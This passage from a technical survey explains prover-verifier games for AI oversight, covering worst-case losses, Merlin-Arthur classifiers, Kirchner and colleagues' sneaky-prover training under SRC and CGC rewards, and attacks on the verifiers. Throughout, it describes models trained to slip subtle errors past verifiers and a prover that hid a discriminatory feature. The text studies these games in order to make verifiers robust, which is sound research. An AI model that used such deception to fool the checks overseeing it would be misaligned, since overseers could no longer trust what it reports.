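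For the other direction, Hammond and Adam-Day make $x=3$ much more common than the other problems. They argue that the verifier then gains most from getting $x=3$ right, so it accepts nearly everything, and the prover copies $x$. This does not follow from the strategies as printed, because all three rules accept the message 1, so at $x=3$ the prover never does better by sending 3. The verifier's best commitment is to mix its first two rules equally. It then accepts every true claim and half of the false ones, and the equilibrium is valid.

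The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. Log loss is an average over problems, while validity depends on the worst problem. Suppose half of all claims are false and the verifier has only two rules, whose verdicts the prover cannot influence. Rule A is right 98% of the time on every claim except one false claim, which comes up once in a thousand problems and which it accepts with probability 99%. Rule B accepts every true claim and accepts each false claim with probability 40%. The average log loss is about 0.025 for rule A and 0.26 for rule B, so the verifier chooses rule A. But rule A is not valid, because its worst-case error rates on true and false claims add up to 1.01, compared with 0.4 for rule B.

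### Losses built from the worst case

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average with the worst case. Let $\ell(x)$ be the probability that the final verdict on problem $x$ is wrong. Their losses are

$$L_p=\max_{x:\,y=1}\ell(x)-\max_{x:\,y=0}\ell(x),\qquad L_v=\max_{x:\,y=1}\ell(x)+\max_{x:\,y=0}\ell(x).$$

The two maxima are the worst error on a true claim and the worst error on a false one. As in the log-loss game, the prover and verifier have the same objective on true claims and opposing objectives on false ones. The verifier's loss is now the sum of the two maxima, which is the quantity that determines validity, so minimizing it favors rule B over rule A.

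The new game, which Hammond and Adam-Day call nip, also lets the verifier ask questions. The two models exchange messages until the verifier gives a verdict. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if the problem has any valid proof system, a prover-verifier pair is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of this game.

The theorem's definition of an approximate equilibrium is loose. The proof lets the prover fall short of its best response by up to 1 minus the smallest total error that any valid pair achieves. If the best pair has a total error of 0.1, the prover can fall short by up to 0.9. So the theorem shows that the game has the right target, but an approximate equilibrium may have a total error of 0.95.

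In the theory of interactive proofs, a total error just below 1 is enough, because the verifier can repeat the conversation. Suppose it accepts each true claim at least 70% of the time and each false claim at most 50%. If it holds 400 conversations about a claim and accepts the claim when more than 60% of them end in acceptance, it will almost never be wrong. Repetition only helps if the verdict varies from one conversation to the next, so it can't correct a verifier that accepts a particular false claim every time.

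### Finding the worst input

These losses are difficult to estimate, because the worst input may not be in the training data. The simplest approach is to minimise the average error and hope that the worst case improves with it. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this works under two conditions:

- For every strategy that the models might learn, the worst error in the sample is close to the worst error over all inputs.
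- The strategy with the lowest average error in the sample has a worst-case error there that is close to the lowest possible.

The sample reveals the true worst case if the inputs form a bounded space and the error changes only gradually between neighbouring inputs. A large enough sample then includes a point near every input, including the worst one, but that sample can be very large. If it takes a million small regions to cover the space, and the rarest has a probability of one in a million, the formula in the proof requires about 17 million examples for 95% confidence. The other condition holds if inputs nearly as bad as the worst one are common enough to raise the average noticeably.

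The assumption of gradual change fits computer code poorly. In Hammond and Adam-Day's own dataset, the median difference between a correct program and its faulty copy is seven single-character edits. A verifier that gives both programs the same verdict must be wrong about one of them.

Alternatively, a third player can search for hard inputs. It picks one true claim and one false claim, and its reward is the verifier's error on the two. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this game has the same equilibria as the original if the verifier commits first, then the prover, and then the third player. This approach could need much less data, but the third player must be able to produce any input, and someone must know the right label for it. A set of test cases could supply the label for code, but nothing comparable exists for a new mathematical conjecture.

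### Anticipating the prover's response

The other difficulty is finding an equilibrium in which the verifier leads. When the verifier changes its weights, its loss changes directly, and it changes again once the prover has responded. The gradient that takes both effects into account is

$$\nabla_v L_v-\nabla_p L_v\,\big(\nabla_p^2 L_p\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_{pv} L_p,$$

where the subscripts show whose weights vary. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The rest predicts how the prover's best response will shift and what that shift will do to the verifier's loss. If the verifier follows this gradient and the prover learns much faster, training that starts near a local verifier-leading equilibrium will probably converge to its neighbourhood.

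This is impractical for large models because the formula inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover. An update called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) takes less computation because it replaces the inverse with the prover's learning rate. The verifier's update then accounts for one training step by the prover instead of its full response. LOLA may fail to converge, but combining it with a related method called LookAhead restores convergence to nearby stable points. In either case, only the verifier should look ahead, because a prover that does so may withhold information.

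### Merlin, Morgana and measurable error rates

Merlin-Arthur classifiers instead handle the worst case with a separate prover that searches for deceptions, and their guarantee depends partly on error rates that experimenters can measure. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues designed them to explain a classifier's decisions (*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, 2022). The verifier, Arthur, must classify an input after seeing only a small part of it, called a feature, such as a few pixels of a picture. Merlin chooses features to help Arthur name the right class, and the separate prover, Morgana, chooses features to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur does not know who sent the feature and may answer "don't know".

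Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code, as the cooperative pair did in the erasure game. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither feature reveals anything about the class. Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then does better by answering "don't know" to both features, and Merlin has to find a feature that only boats or only islands have.

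With two classes, $c(x)=\pm1$, the objective for a given Merlin $M$ is

$$\epsilon_M=\min_A\max_{\hat M}\ \Pr_x\big[A(M(x))\neq c(x)\ \text{ or }\ A(\hat M(x))=-c(x)\big].$$

The worst-case loss is the share of inputs on which Arthur either fails with Merlin's feature or names the wrong class after seeing Morgana's. Arthur minimises this loss against the best possible Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, if the resulting loss is $\epsilon_M$, Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set containing at least $1-\epsilon_M$ of the data. Merlin can use any strategy, but Morgana must try every possible feature. This is feasible for small tables of data, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns out of 14, but not for images.

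A small example shows why the guarantee covers only part of the data. One class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. The other class has six pictures, each of a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails only on the two crowded pictures out of 14. Yet each fish and each fruit appears exactly once in each class, so no single feature is informative about the class over the whole dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with $\kappa$, which is 6 here.

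Their second theorem drops the perfect Morgana and covers the whole dataset. It concerns the average precision of Merlin's features, meaning how often an input that contains the chosen feature belongs to the class Merlin used it for. Let $\epsilon_c$ be Arthur's error rate with Merlin and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana succeeds, each taken for the class where it is higher, and write $r=\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha$. Then

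$$\text{precision}\ \ge\ (1-\epsilon_c)-\frac{r}{(1-\epsilon_c)+r/B}.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares Morgana with Merlin on inputs that contain a feature Merlin has used successfully. With both measured error rates at 5% and $B$, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ all equal to 1, the lower bound on precision is 0.90. If Morgana is only a tenth as successful as Merlin ($\alpha=0.1$), the bound falls to about 0.61. With $\alpha=1$ and the $\kappa$ of 6 from the fish example, it is 0.71.

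The error rates are easy to measure on test data, but the constants are not. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ stay moderate, and acknowledge that they cannot currently confirm this for $\kappa$ on a given dataset. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their method, also warns that a large $\kappa$ lets Merlin use uninformative features without harming either error rate. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. They also construct a dataset where this fails, because Merlin's features are easy to find in one class but finding them in the other requires solving a problem believed to be intractable. Similarly, if an outside auditor tests a company's classifier with their own Morgana, her low success rate is reassuring only if she is about as capable as the company's Merlin.

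In training, the min-max objective becomes a pair of average log losses. Write $A_c$, $A_0$ for the probabilities that Arthur gives to the right class and to "don't know". Arthur minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big[-\log A_c\big]_{\text{Merlin}}+\gamma\,\big[-\log(A_c+A_0)\big]_{\text{Morgana}}.$$

Merlin minimises the first bracket and Morgana maximises the second. Answering "don't know" gives Arthur a much larger loss when the feature came from Merlin than when it came from Morgana. If he puts 10% on the right class and 80% on "don't know", the loss is about 2.3 with Merlin and 0.1 with Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues generally set $\gamma$ above one half to prioritise soundness.

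One of their experiments used census records and trained the classifier to accept only men, while penalising Merlin for showing Arthur the "sex" column. Merlin could show one column per person. When Arthur's loss left out Morgana, Merlin hid the discrimination by showing education for men and working hours for women. With $\gamma=0.67$, Merlin showed the "sex" column despite the same penalty. A penalty about three times as large made Merlin hide it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. These runs excluded marital status and family relationship, which are strongly correlated with sex. With those columns included and the larger penalty, Arthur reached 71%, mostly from the relationship column. This agrees with the theory, which guarantees that a feature is informative but not that it is an acceptable basis for a decision.

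The other experiment tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The measured precision was always above the bound, close to it for large features and far from it for very small ones. This result supports the assumption about the constants, but only on data simple enough that precision can be measured directly.

### Two tasks, five protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day treat both earlier games as special cases of one framework and compare them with their own. The table uses their names for the protocols, adp for the one-message game and mac for Merlin-Arthur.

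| Protocol | Provers | What the verifier receives | What ideal players could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | One | One message | NP |
| mac | Two, one helpful and one misleading | One message from a prover picked at random | MA (like NP, but with a verifier that can use randomness) |
| debate | Two, with opposing goals | Arguments from both sides over several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Answers to its questions | PSPACE |
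| mnip | Two, with the same goal | Answers from each prover, questioned separately | NEXP (larger still) |

Two provers with the same goal help in theory because they cannot coordinate their answers during questioning, so the verifier can cross-examine them.

The experiments trained the models with ordinary rewards for individual verdicts rather than optimising the worst-case losses directly. They used no third player to pick hard inputs and no opponent-aware updates. The results therefore compare forms of conversation and do not test the theorem. Hammond and Adam-Day list this among their limitations and conclude in their conference slides that there is "still much progress to be made on training algorithms".

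The first task was to decide whether two graphs, each with 7 to 11 nodes, are isomorphic, meaning one is a relabelled copy of the other. The dataset had 10,000 pairs. Both models used graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes once per layer. The prover had five layers and the verifier two, so the verifier could not distinguish some pairs unaided. The models were trained with reinforcement learning. Each message pointed to nodes in the graphs.

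With nip, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while the adp, debate and mnip verifiers did not improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple solution for a verifier that can ask questions. The verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the prover can return a similar node, the graphs are probably isomorphic. An adp verifier cannot ask questions, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. The experiment shows that a network can learn to ask useful questions, but it is not a fair comparison of the protocols.

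Hammond and Adam-Day varied the verifier's size and compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages. The trained prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but was large enough to learn to use the prover's answers. The smallest verifiers failed with either prover. Accuracy also rose abruptly when the amount of data reached about 10,000 pairs.

The second task was to judge whether a Python program meets a written specification. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming problems with correct, human-written solutions. For each problem, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert a subtle bug into one solution, and checked that the result failed at least one test. The larger GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. In nip, the prover was told to use answers of limited length to get the program accepted, whether or not it was correct.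 In one conversation after training, the verifier asked how a program handled ties, negative numbers and lists with a single element, and then accepted the program.

All protocols ended with somewhat higher accuracy than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip gained the most, around 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also report that nip and mnip had a lower false-negative rate than the other protocols and kept a high true-positive rate. These are the same finding, because the two rates add up to 1. The verifiers accepted more of the correct programs, but this finding does not measure how many faulty ones they accepted.

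Most protocols also had a much smaller share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten runs, and mnip had the smallest. Part of this advantage may come from less consistent verdicts, since a verifier whose verdicts vary is less likely to be wrong in all ten runs. After training, the verifier on its own was right nearly every time on some programs and wrong nearly every time on others. Most of the verifiers that talked to provers still changed their verdicts from run to run on many programs.

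### How filtering taught verifiers to reject

Hammond and Adam-Day trained the language models by expert iteration. In each of eight rounds, the models produced new conversations (rollouts). They then fine-tuned the verifier from its original weights on all the rollouts collected so far in which its verdict was correct.

This works badly for a verifier that initially rejects most programs. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, half of them on correct programs, it correctly accepts 100 programs and correctly rejects 450. The filter keeps these 550, so 82% of the training examples end in rejection. The filter also discards the 400 rollouts in which the verifier rejected a correct program, which are the mistakes that training most needs to correct.

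The verifier trained alone and the debate verifier both started with low acceptance rates, and expert iteration made them worse. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that debate suffers because the prover arguing for rejection has the easier case. It only has to point to one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line.

Their remedy, stabilised expert iteration, applies the usual filter to only some of each round's rollouts. It keeps all the others and replaces the verifier's verdict on each with the true label. The relabelled share starts at 80% and falls steadily to zero by the end of training. In the example above, relabelling 800 of the 1,000 rollouts would give 400 acceptances and 400 rejections. The filter would add about 20 acceptances and 90 rejections from the other 200, so acceptances would make up 46% of the data instead of 18%.

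The change largely stopped the slide towards rejection. It also reduced the share of programs that were always misjudged for every protocol, especially debate. Average accuracy under the interactive protocols changed little, rising for some and falling for others. But the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, which Hammond and Adam-Day attribute to the new scheme's similarity to ordinary supervised training.

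This considerably weakens the case for interaction. The gain of around 11% was relative to a verifier whose training data had pushed it towards rejection. With better data, that verifier's accuracy rose sharply while the interactive verifiers' accuracy stayed roughly the same, so much of the gap must have closed. A developer with labelled programs might get most of the benefit by training the verifier on the labels, without a prover.

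A comparison of untrained models supports interaction more strongly, since the filter cannot have affected it. At all three of the dataset's difficulty levels, GPT-4o-mini judged programs more accurately when it could question GPT-4o than when it worked alone. However, the untrained verifier was biased towards rejecting programs when it worked alone, despite extensive work on its prompt. A prover that always argues for acceptance might improve the verifier's accuracy just by offsetting that bias, without making it any better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

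## What the prover is rewarded for

In Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiments, the provers argued about programs they had not written. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the prover writes the solution itself, so its reward can depend on whether the answer is right as well as on the verifier's score. Developers can combine these two signals in several ways, and the choice affects which mistakes the prover makes and therefore which ones the verifier is trained on in the next round.

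### One model in two roles

A single language model plays both provers. In both roles, it receives a prompt to write a detailed solution to a school maths problem. For the sneaky role, the prompt adds a "dishonest mode" notice and instructions to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. Because the two roles share weights, training in one can change the model's behaviour in the other.

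Write $h$ and $s$ for the solutions that the model gives to a problem in the helpful and sneaky roles, and $v$ for the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if a solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier's loss averages over the two roles:

$$L_v=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[l(v(h),c(h))\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[l(v(s),c(s))\big].$$

Here $l$ can be any loss that is zero when the score equals the label and positive otherwise, such as cross-entropy. The prover's reward has the same structure:

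$$R_p=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(h),c(h))\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(s),1-c(s))\big].$$

The second argument of $r$ is $q$, which is 1 if the solution is role-aligned and 0 otherwise. The theorem allows any reward function $r(v,q)$ that meets two conditions:

1. $r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)$ for all scores $v_1$ and $v_2$. A role-aligned solution always earns more than a misaligned one, even if the verifier rejects the first and fully accepts the second.
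2. $r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)$ whenever $v_1>v_2$. Of two role-aligned solutions, the more convincing one earns more.

For example, $r=q(1+v)$ meets both, because it pays between 1 and 2 for a role-aligned solution and nothing for a misaligned one.

### The theorem and its hidden assumption

The theorem assumes that the verifier moves first, that the prover can pair any problem with any solution, and that every problem has at least one right solution and one wrong one. Under these assumptions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they are part of a verifier-leading equilibrium. Completeness here has its stricter meaning, which also requires the helpful prover to get every problem right.

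Suppose first that the pair is complete and sound. The helpful prover earns $r(1,1)$, the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover earns $r(0,1)$ for any wrong solution, because the verifier gives all of them a score of zero. A correct solution would be role-misaligned and would earn it less, by the first condition. The verifier also has zero loss, so no player can do better.

The proof of the other direction starts from an equilibrium in which the verifier's loss is zero, and derives three things:

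- The helpful prover is right on every problem. If it were wrong on one, it could switch to a right solution and earn more, by the first condition.
- The verifier gives each of these right solutions a score of 1, since its loss would otherwise be positive.
- The verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0. If some wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it. If its present solution is wrong, that solution scores zero, so the switch pays by the second condition. If its present solution is right, the switch pays by the first.

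The proof's weak point is its starting assumption that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium, which Kirchner and colleagues take as known. Kim and Lee, who adapt the proof to their own game, justify the assumption by noting that a perfect classifier has zero loss, so a verifier that moves first will choose some rule with zero loss. They add that this rule need not be a perfect classifier. The verifier can reject right solutions in an unfamiliar form, as long as it fully accepts at least one right solution to each problem and gives every wrong solution a zero. A verifier that meets these two conditions is, by definition, complete and sound. The theorem therefore shows that the game will select a complete and sound verifier if the developers' model can represent one, and Anil and colleagues made much the same assumption about what the model can represent.

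A verifier a thousand times smaller than the prover may have no rule that separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. Suppose that every solution to some problem includes a long division that the verifier cannot check, so it has to give the helpful prover's correct solution and the sneaky prover's incorrect one the same score $p$. Each prover supplies half of the solutions, so the verifier's cross-entropy on this problem is $-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p)$, which reaches its minimum of about 0.69 at $p=\tfrac12$. The verifier has then made its best commitment and both provers are playing their best responses, but the verifier neither accepts the correct solution nor rejects the incorrect one.

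The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one reward over another if both meet its conditions, because all such rewards lead to the same equilibria when a perfect rule exists. Experiments are needed to find out which reward works best in training.

### Three rewards applied to one batch

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. They trained the verifier to compare solutions rather than to estimate probabilities, so its score $V$ can be any real number.

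The first reward is signed relative convincingness (SRC). The prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role, and $V'$ is a solution's score minus the batch average:

$$R_{\text{SRC}}=\begin{cases}(2q-1)\,V' & \text{if } V'>0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A solution that scores above average receives a reward equal to its margin above the average if it is role-aligned, and a penalty of the same size if it is not. All other solutions receive a reward of −1.

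Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) looks at role-alignment first:

$$R_{\text{CGC}}=\begin{cases}V & \text{if } q=1,\\ -2 & \text{if } q=0.\end{cases}$$

The constant −2 was lower than almost all of the verifier's scores. The last reward is convincingness alone, $R=V$. It assigns no roles and doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues call training with it "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it.

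Suppose the prover writes four solutions in the sneaky role, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the relative scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

| Answer | Score | SRC | CGC | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 1.5 | −2 if helpful, 2 here | 2 |
| Right | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

SRC and CGC both give the convincing wrong answer the highest reward. Of the two middle solutions, CGC rewards the unconvincing wrong answer more than the convincing right one, as the theorem's first condition requires. SRC reverses this order, although the prover's task was to be wrong, and so violates that condition. It also violates the second, because it would give −1 to any two wrong answers below the average, even if one were much more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately departed from the theory to prioritize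 convincingness over role-alignment, and found that this helped training converge.

Reinforcement learning makes a solution more likely when its reward is above the batch average, which is −0.25 under SRC and −0.5 under CGC. The unconvincing wrong answer earns 0.75 less than average under SRC and 0.5 more than average under CGC. A sneaky prover trained with CGC can therefore raise its reward just by being wrong more often, whereas one trained with SRC has to become convincing first.

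However, SRC does not always reward convincing solutions more than unconvincing ones. A misaligned solution that scores more than 1 point above the average earns less than −1, which is worse than the reward for an unconvincing solution. If the prover had written the same four solutions in the helpful role, the top-scoring one, a convincing wrong answer, would have earned −1.5, the lowest reward in the batch.

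SRC can also push a sneaky prover towards right answers. Suppose three of its four solutions are right and score 2, and the fourth is wrong and scores −1. The average score is 1.25, so each right answer gets a reward of −0.75 and the wrong one gets −1. If wrong answers are rare and the verifier scores them low, the prover gets a higher reward for being right. CGC would give the right answers −2 and the wrong one −1, which pushes the prover towards wrong answers.

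### Training with SRC

Within each round of SRC training, the helpful and sneaky provers both became steadily more convincing to the verifier, but their accuracy rose and fell. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly improved, then dropped some towards the end of the round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this drop may come from sharing weights with the sneaky prover. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually found wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones. With each round, the sneaky prover took more training steps to fall below 10% accuracy.

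The mistakes in the sneaky solutions also changed. Early solutions often had several obvious errors or wandered off the subject. In one, the prover answered a question about unsold lemonade by speculating about the seller's relatives. Later ones were mostly sound but had a flaw in one place. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the solutions, the average rating of the sneaky ones rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low.

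OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a general-audience summary of the research, gives two sneaky solutions to the same problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The round 1 solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The round 3 solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 times 5, or 15, and her father's as 5 times 15, or 75. A verifier could catch the first error by redoing the multiplication. In the second solution every multiplication is right, so the verifier has to compare the numbers with the wording of the problem. The false division in the paint problem also came from round 3, however, so the errors did not progress cleanly from one type to another.

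OpenAI attributes the change to training the verifier on past deceptions, which forces the prover to find new ones. In this account, training ends once the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier with wrong solutions. But a sneaky prover can also stop producing convincing wrong solutions because SRC has pushed it towards right ones, or because its training budget has run out. Telling whether the verifier has improved requires attacks by separate provers.

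### Attacks on the SRC-trained verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers to attack the verifiers from five rounds of SRC training. They ran three attacks on each verifier, one with each reward. Attackers generally needed more steps to find an exploit in verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all the sneaky attacks after round 0, within a limit of 8,000 steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to the SRC and convincingness-only attackers until round 4.

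This is fairly good evidence that the verifiers improved. The attackers shared no weights with a helpful prover, so the rising step counts cannot be a side effect of weight sharing. Two of the three attackers also had a reward that the verifier had not faced in training.

The three attacks test different things. The convincingness-only attacker succeeds when its accuracy falls below 20%, which will usually happen only if wrong answers score higher than right ones. A useless verifier that gave every neatly written solution the same high score could pass this test, because the attacker would have no incentive to answer wrongly. The SRC attacker may settle on right answers if its early wrong ones score badly, and then it never reaches the 95% rate of wrong answers needed to succeed. The CGC attacker earns more for any wrong answer than for a right one, so its failure is better evidence that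 convincing wrong answers are hard to find. A verifier that resists all three attacks is therefore more credible than one that resists only one.

Balanced best-of-n also improved over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested each verifier on up to 2,560 solutions per problem from the same round's helpful prover, so both models changed between rounds. Part of the gain may come from helpful provers whose solutions are easier to judge, rather than from better verifiers. The game is still meant to produce such gains if the two models will be used together. Measuring the verifier's improvement alone would require testing the verifiers from all rounds on the same solutions.

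### CGC and the problem of separation

CGC meets the theorem's conditions more closely than SRC but gave worse results. Kirchner and colleagues ended each CGC round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones and less than 5% of the sneaky prover's answers were right. The number of steps this took fell from round 1 to round 3 and started to rise only from round 5, though it should have risen every round if the verifier had been improving steadily. The sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly, while its convincingness rose more slowly than under SRC. The batch example suggests this would happen, because CGC rewards the prover for being wrong before it has learned to be convincing.

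Kirchner and colleagues suspect that separation is the cause, because under CGC the two roles soon develop different styles. If the next verifier learns only to recognise those styles, the sneaky prover can fool it by changing its style.

To measure separation, they trained a very small model, a discriminator, to tell which role had written a solution. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of prover training and reported its ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a random sneaky one. An AUC of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means chance. Under SRC, the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under CGC, the two roles remained easy to tell apart in every round.

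The discriminator was so small that it must have relied mostly on surface features. This supports the hypothesis by showing that a shortcut was available to the verifier, but it doesn't show that the verifier used it. The causation could also run the other way. If a verifier fails to improve for some other reason, the sneaky prover can keep fooling it with solutions that look nothing like the helpful ones, so the roles stay separate.

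The value near 0.5 under SRC could also have a less favorable explanation. SRC may have pushed the sneaky prover towards right answers in the last round, in which case both roles would have been writing the same kind of solution and no discriminator could have told them apart. Comparing only the wrong solutions from each role would help rule this out. Rewriting all solutions in one style before training the verifier would test the hypothesis more directly. If separation is holding CGC back, its verifiers should then improve.

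### Convincingness without roles

Training on convincingness alone avoids this form of separation, because one prover with one prompt writes both right and wrong solutions. Only the verifier's training needs labels, as in Anil and colleagues' game. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every saved version of the prover and added them to the next verifier's data.

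In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to exploit verifiers of all sizes, though the trend partly reversed for one of them. Several verifiers eventually lasted the full 8,000 steps without being exploited. Balanced best-of-n also improved. However, robustness to a prover that only seeks a high score did not reliably carry over to provers that had to give wrong answers. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers with sneaky provers trained on SRC or CGC, the number of steps to an exploit rose in some cases and not in others.

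The reward is a likely explanation. A prover rewarded only for a high score learns to write a wrong solution only if it scores higher than the right ones. Suppose the verifier gives a problem's best right solution 0.99 and a subtly wrong one 0.95. The prover will learn to write the right solution, and the verifier may see few examples of the subtle error. In verifier-first play, the verifier would have no incentive to correct the 0.95 score, because this prover never sends the wrong solution, whereas a sneaky prover would.

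This training is still useful if the verifier will only be used to reward a model that tries to score well. It gives much weaker protection if someone might deliberately look for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

### How much the comparison can bear

Kirchner and colleagues found SRC the most effective of the three rewards, but they did not tune all three equally. The main setting they tuned was the share of each earlier round's solutions in the verifier's data. For SRC, they chose the shares by checking whether robustness rose over the rounds with one size of verifier, which had a thousandth of the prover's compute. They tuned the shares separately for the reward for convincingness alone, but reused the SRC shares for CGC. If CGC produces more separation, it might need a different mixture, such as one with more solutions from the untrained prover, whose right and wrong answers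 have the same style. They acknowledge that CGC might also have needed other settings or more rounds.

Choosing the mixture by whether robustness rose also makes the SRC result look somewhat better for that size of verifier. The rise at other sizes is stronger evidence, because the same mixture was used there without further tuning.

The stopping rules also differed. Some SRC rounds ran for a fixed number of steps and others ended at an exploit, while the CGC and convincingness-only rounds each had their own criterion. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and those that did not. But the stopping rule affects the verifier's training data as well as the step count, because the verifier learns from whatever the prover has written by the time the round ends. The case against CGC also rests on how its training went. Kirchner and colleagues report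 separate attacks only on the verifiers trained with SRC and with convincingness alone, so the robustness of CGC's verifiers is unknown.

These results all come from one set of school maths problems, which Kirchner and colleagues enlarged with 100,000 synthetic ones. They describe the problems as relatively easy and the solutions as quite standardised. Standardised solutions may make separation less of a problem than in essays or long programs, where two provers have more room to develop different styles. Some of the maths data used to prepare the prover came from the same set, but training dynamics were similar when they started from a model without that preparation.

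The comparison therefore supports the claim that SRC worked as a reward in this setting. It does not establish that CGC is a bad reward, let alone that a reward should break the theorem's conditions.

### A partial replication

Kim and Lee reproduced the game with open models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Training was otherwise too slow, so they divided the relative scores by their standard deviation and told the sneaky prover the right answer, which let it avoid that answer without solving the problem. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round. It ended at 22.3%, compared with 57.0% for a model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores within eight passes through the data.

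The sneaky prover stalled, which is weak evidence that the verifier becomes more robust. Kim and Lee trained only a small set of added weights in the prover, which limited the deceptions it could learn, and they did not attack the verifier with new provers. They also did not compare SRC with CGC, so their replication does not show which reward is better.

For their own game, they designed a reward that closes SRC's loophole. In the sneaky role, a wrong answer with an above-average score earns its normalised score, and everything else earns −2. The four solutions in the table would earn about 1.3, −2, −2 and −2. The prover can no longer gain by giving convincing right answers, as it can under SRC, or unconvincing wrong ones, as it can under CGC. The drawback is that some batches provide no training signal. For example, if three right answers score 2 and a wrong one scores −1, all four earn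 −2. Telling the sneaky prover the right answer makes such batches less likely.

### Rewards that require a real and undetected error

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an even stricter rule for single steps of a solution. A sneaky generator rewrites a correct step as a wrong one, and a critic, which plays the verifier, judges the result. The generator earns +1 if the step is really wrong and the critic misses it, and −1 otherwise. To check whether a step is wrong without human labels, *SPC* has a language model finish the solution many times from the original step and from the altered one. It uses the pair only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

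A generator that almost always loses can learn little from an all-or-nothing reward. Chen and colleagues train theirs on equal numbers of successes, altered steps that did no harm, and errors that the critic caught. They also found that the critic learned more from evenly matched games. The first generator was weaker than the first critic, and the gap widened after both had trained for one round. They therefore paired the improved generator with the old critic to produce the second round of data. Their approach suggests that always training against the latest verifier is not necessarily best.

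Separation looks like a serious risk in this design, because every wrong step comes from the generator and every correct one from ordinary solutions. A critic could score perfectly in training by recognising the generator's style. But the critic's accuracy also rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a human-annotated benchmark. The sneaky generator did not write those steps, so the critic must have learned something about errors in general. The benchmark does not measure how well the critic would perform against a new generator trained to fool it.

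Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, apply a similar idea to reward models, which score answers to open-ended requests by predicting what people would prefer. With no right answer to compare against, they treat a low score from a second reward model as a sign that a response is bad. If $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second model, the attacker earns

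$$\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T,\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the same request, and $\lambda$ is usually above 1. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Like SRC, this reward puts being convincing before being bad, but it does so without exception. It rewards a response for being bad only if the response is convincing.

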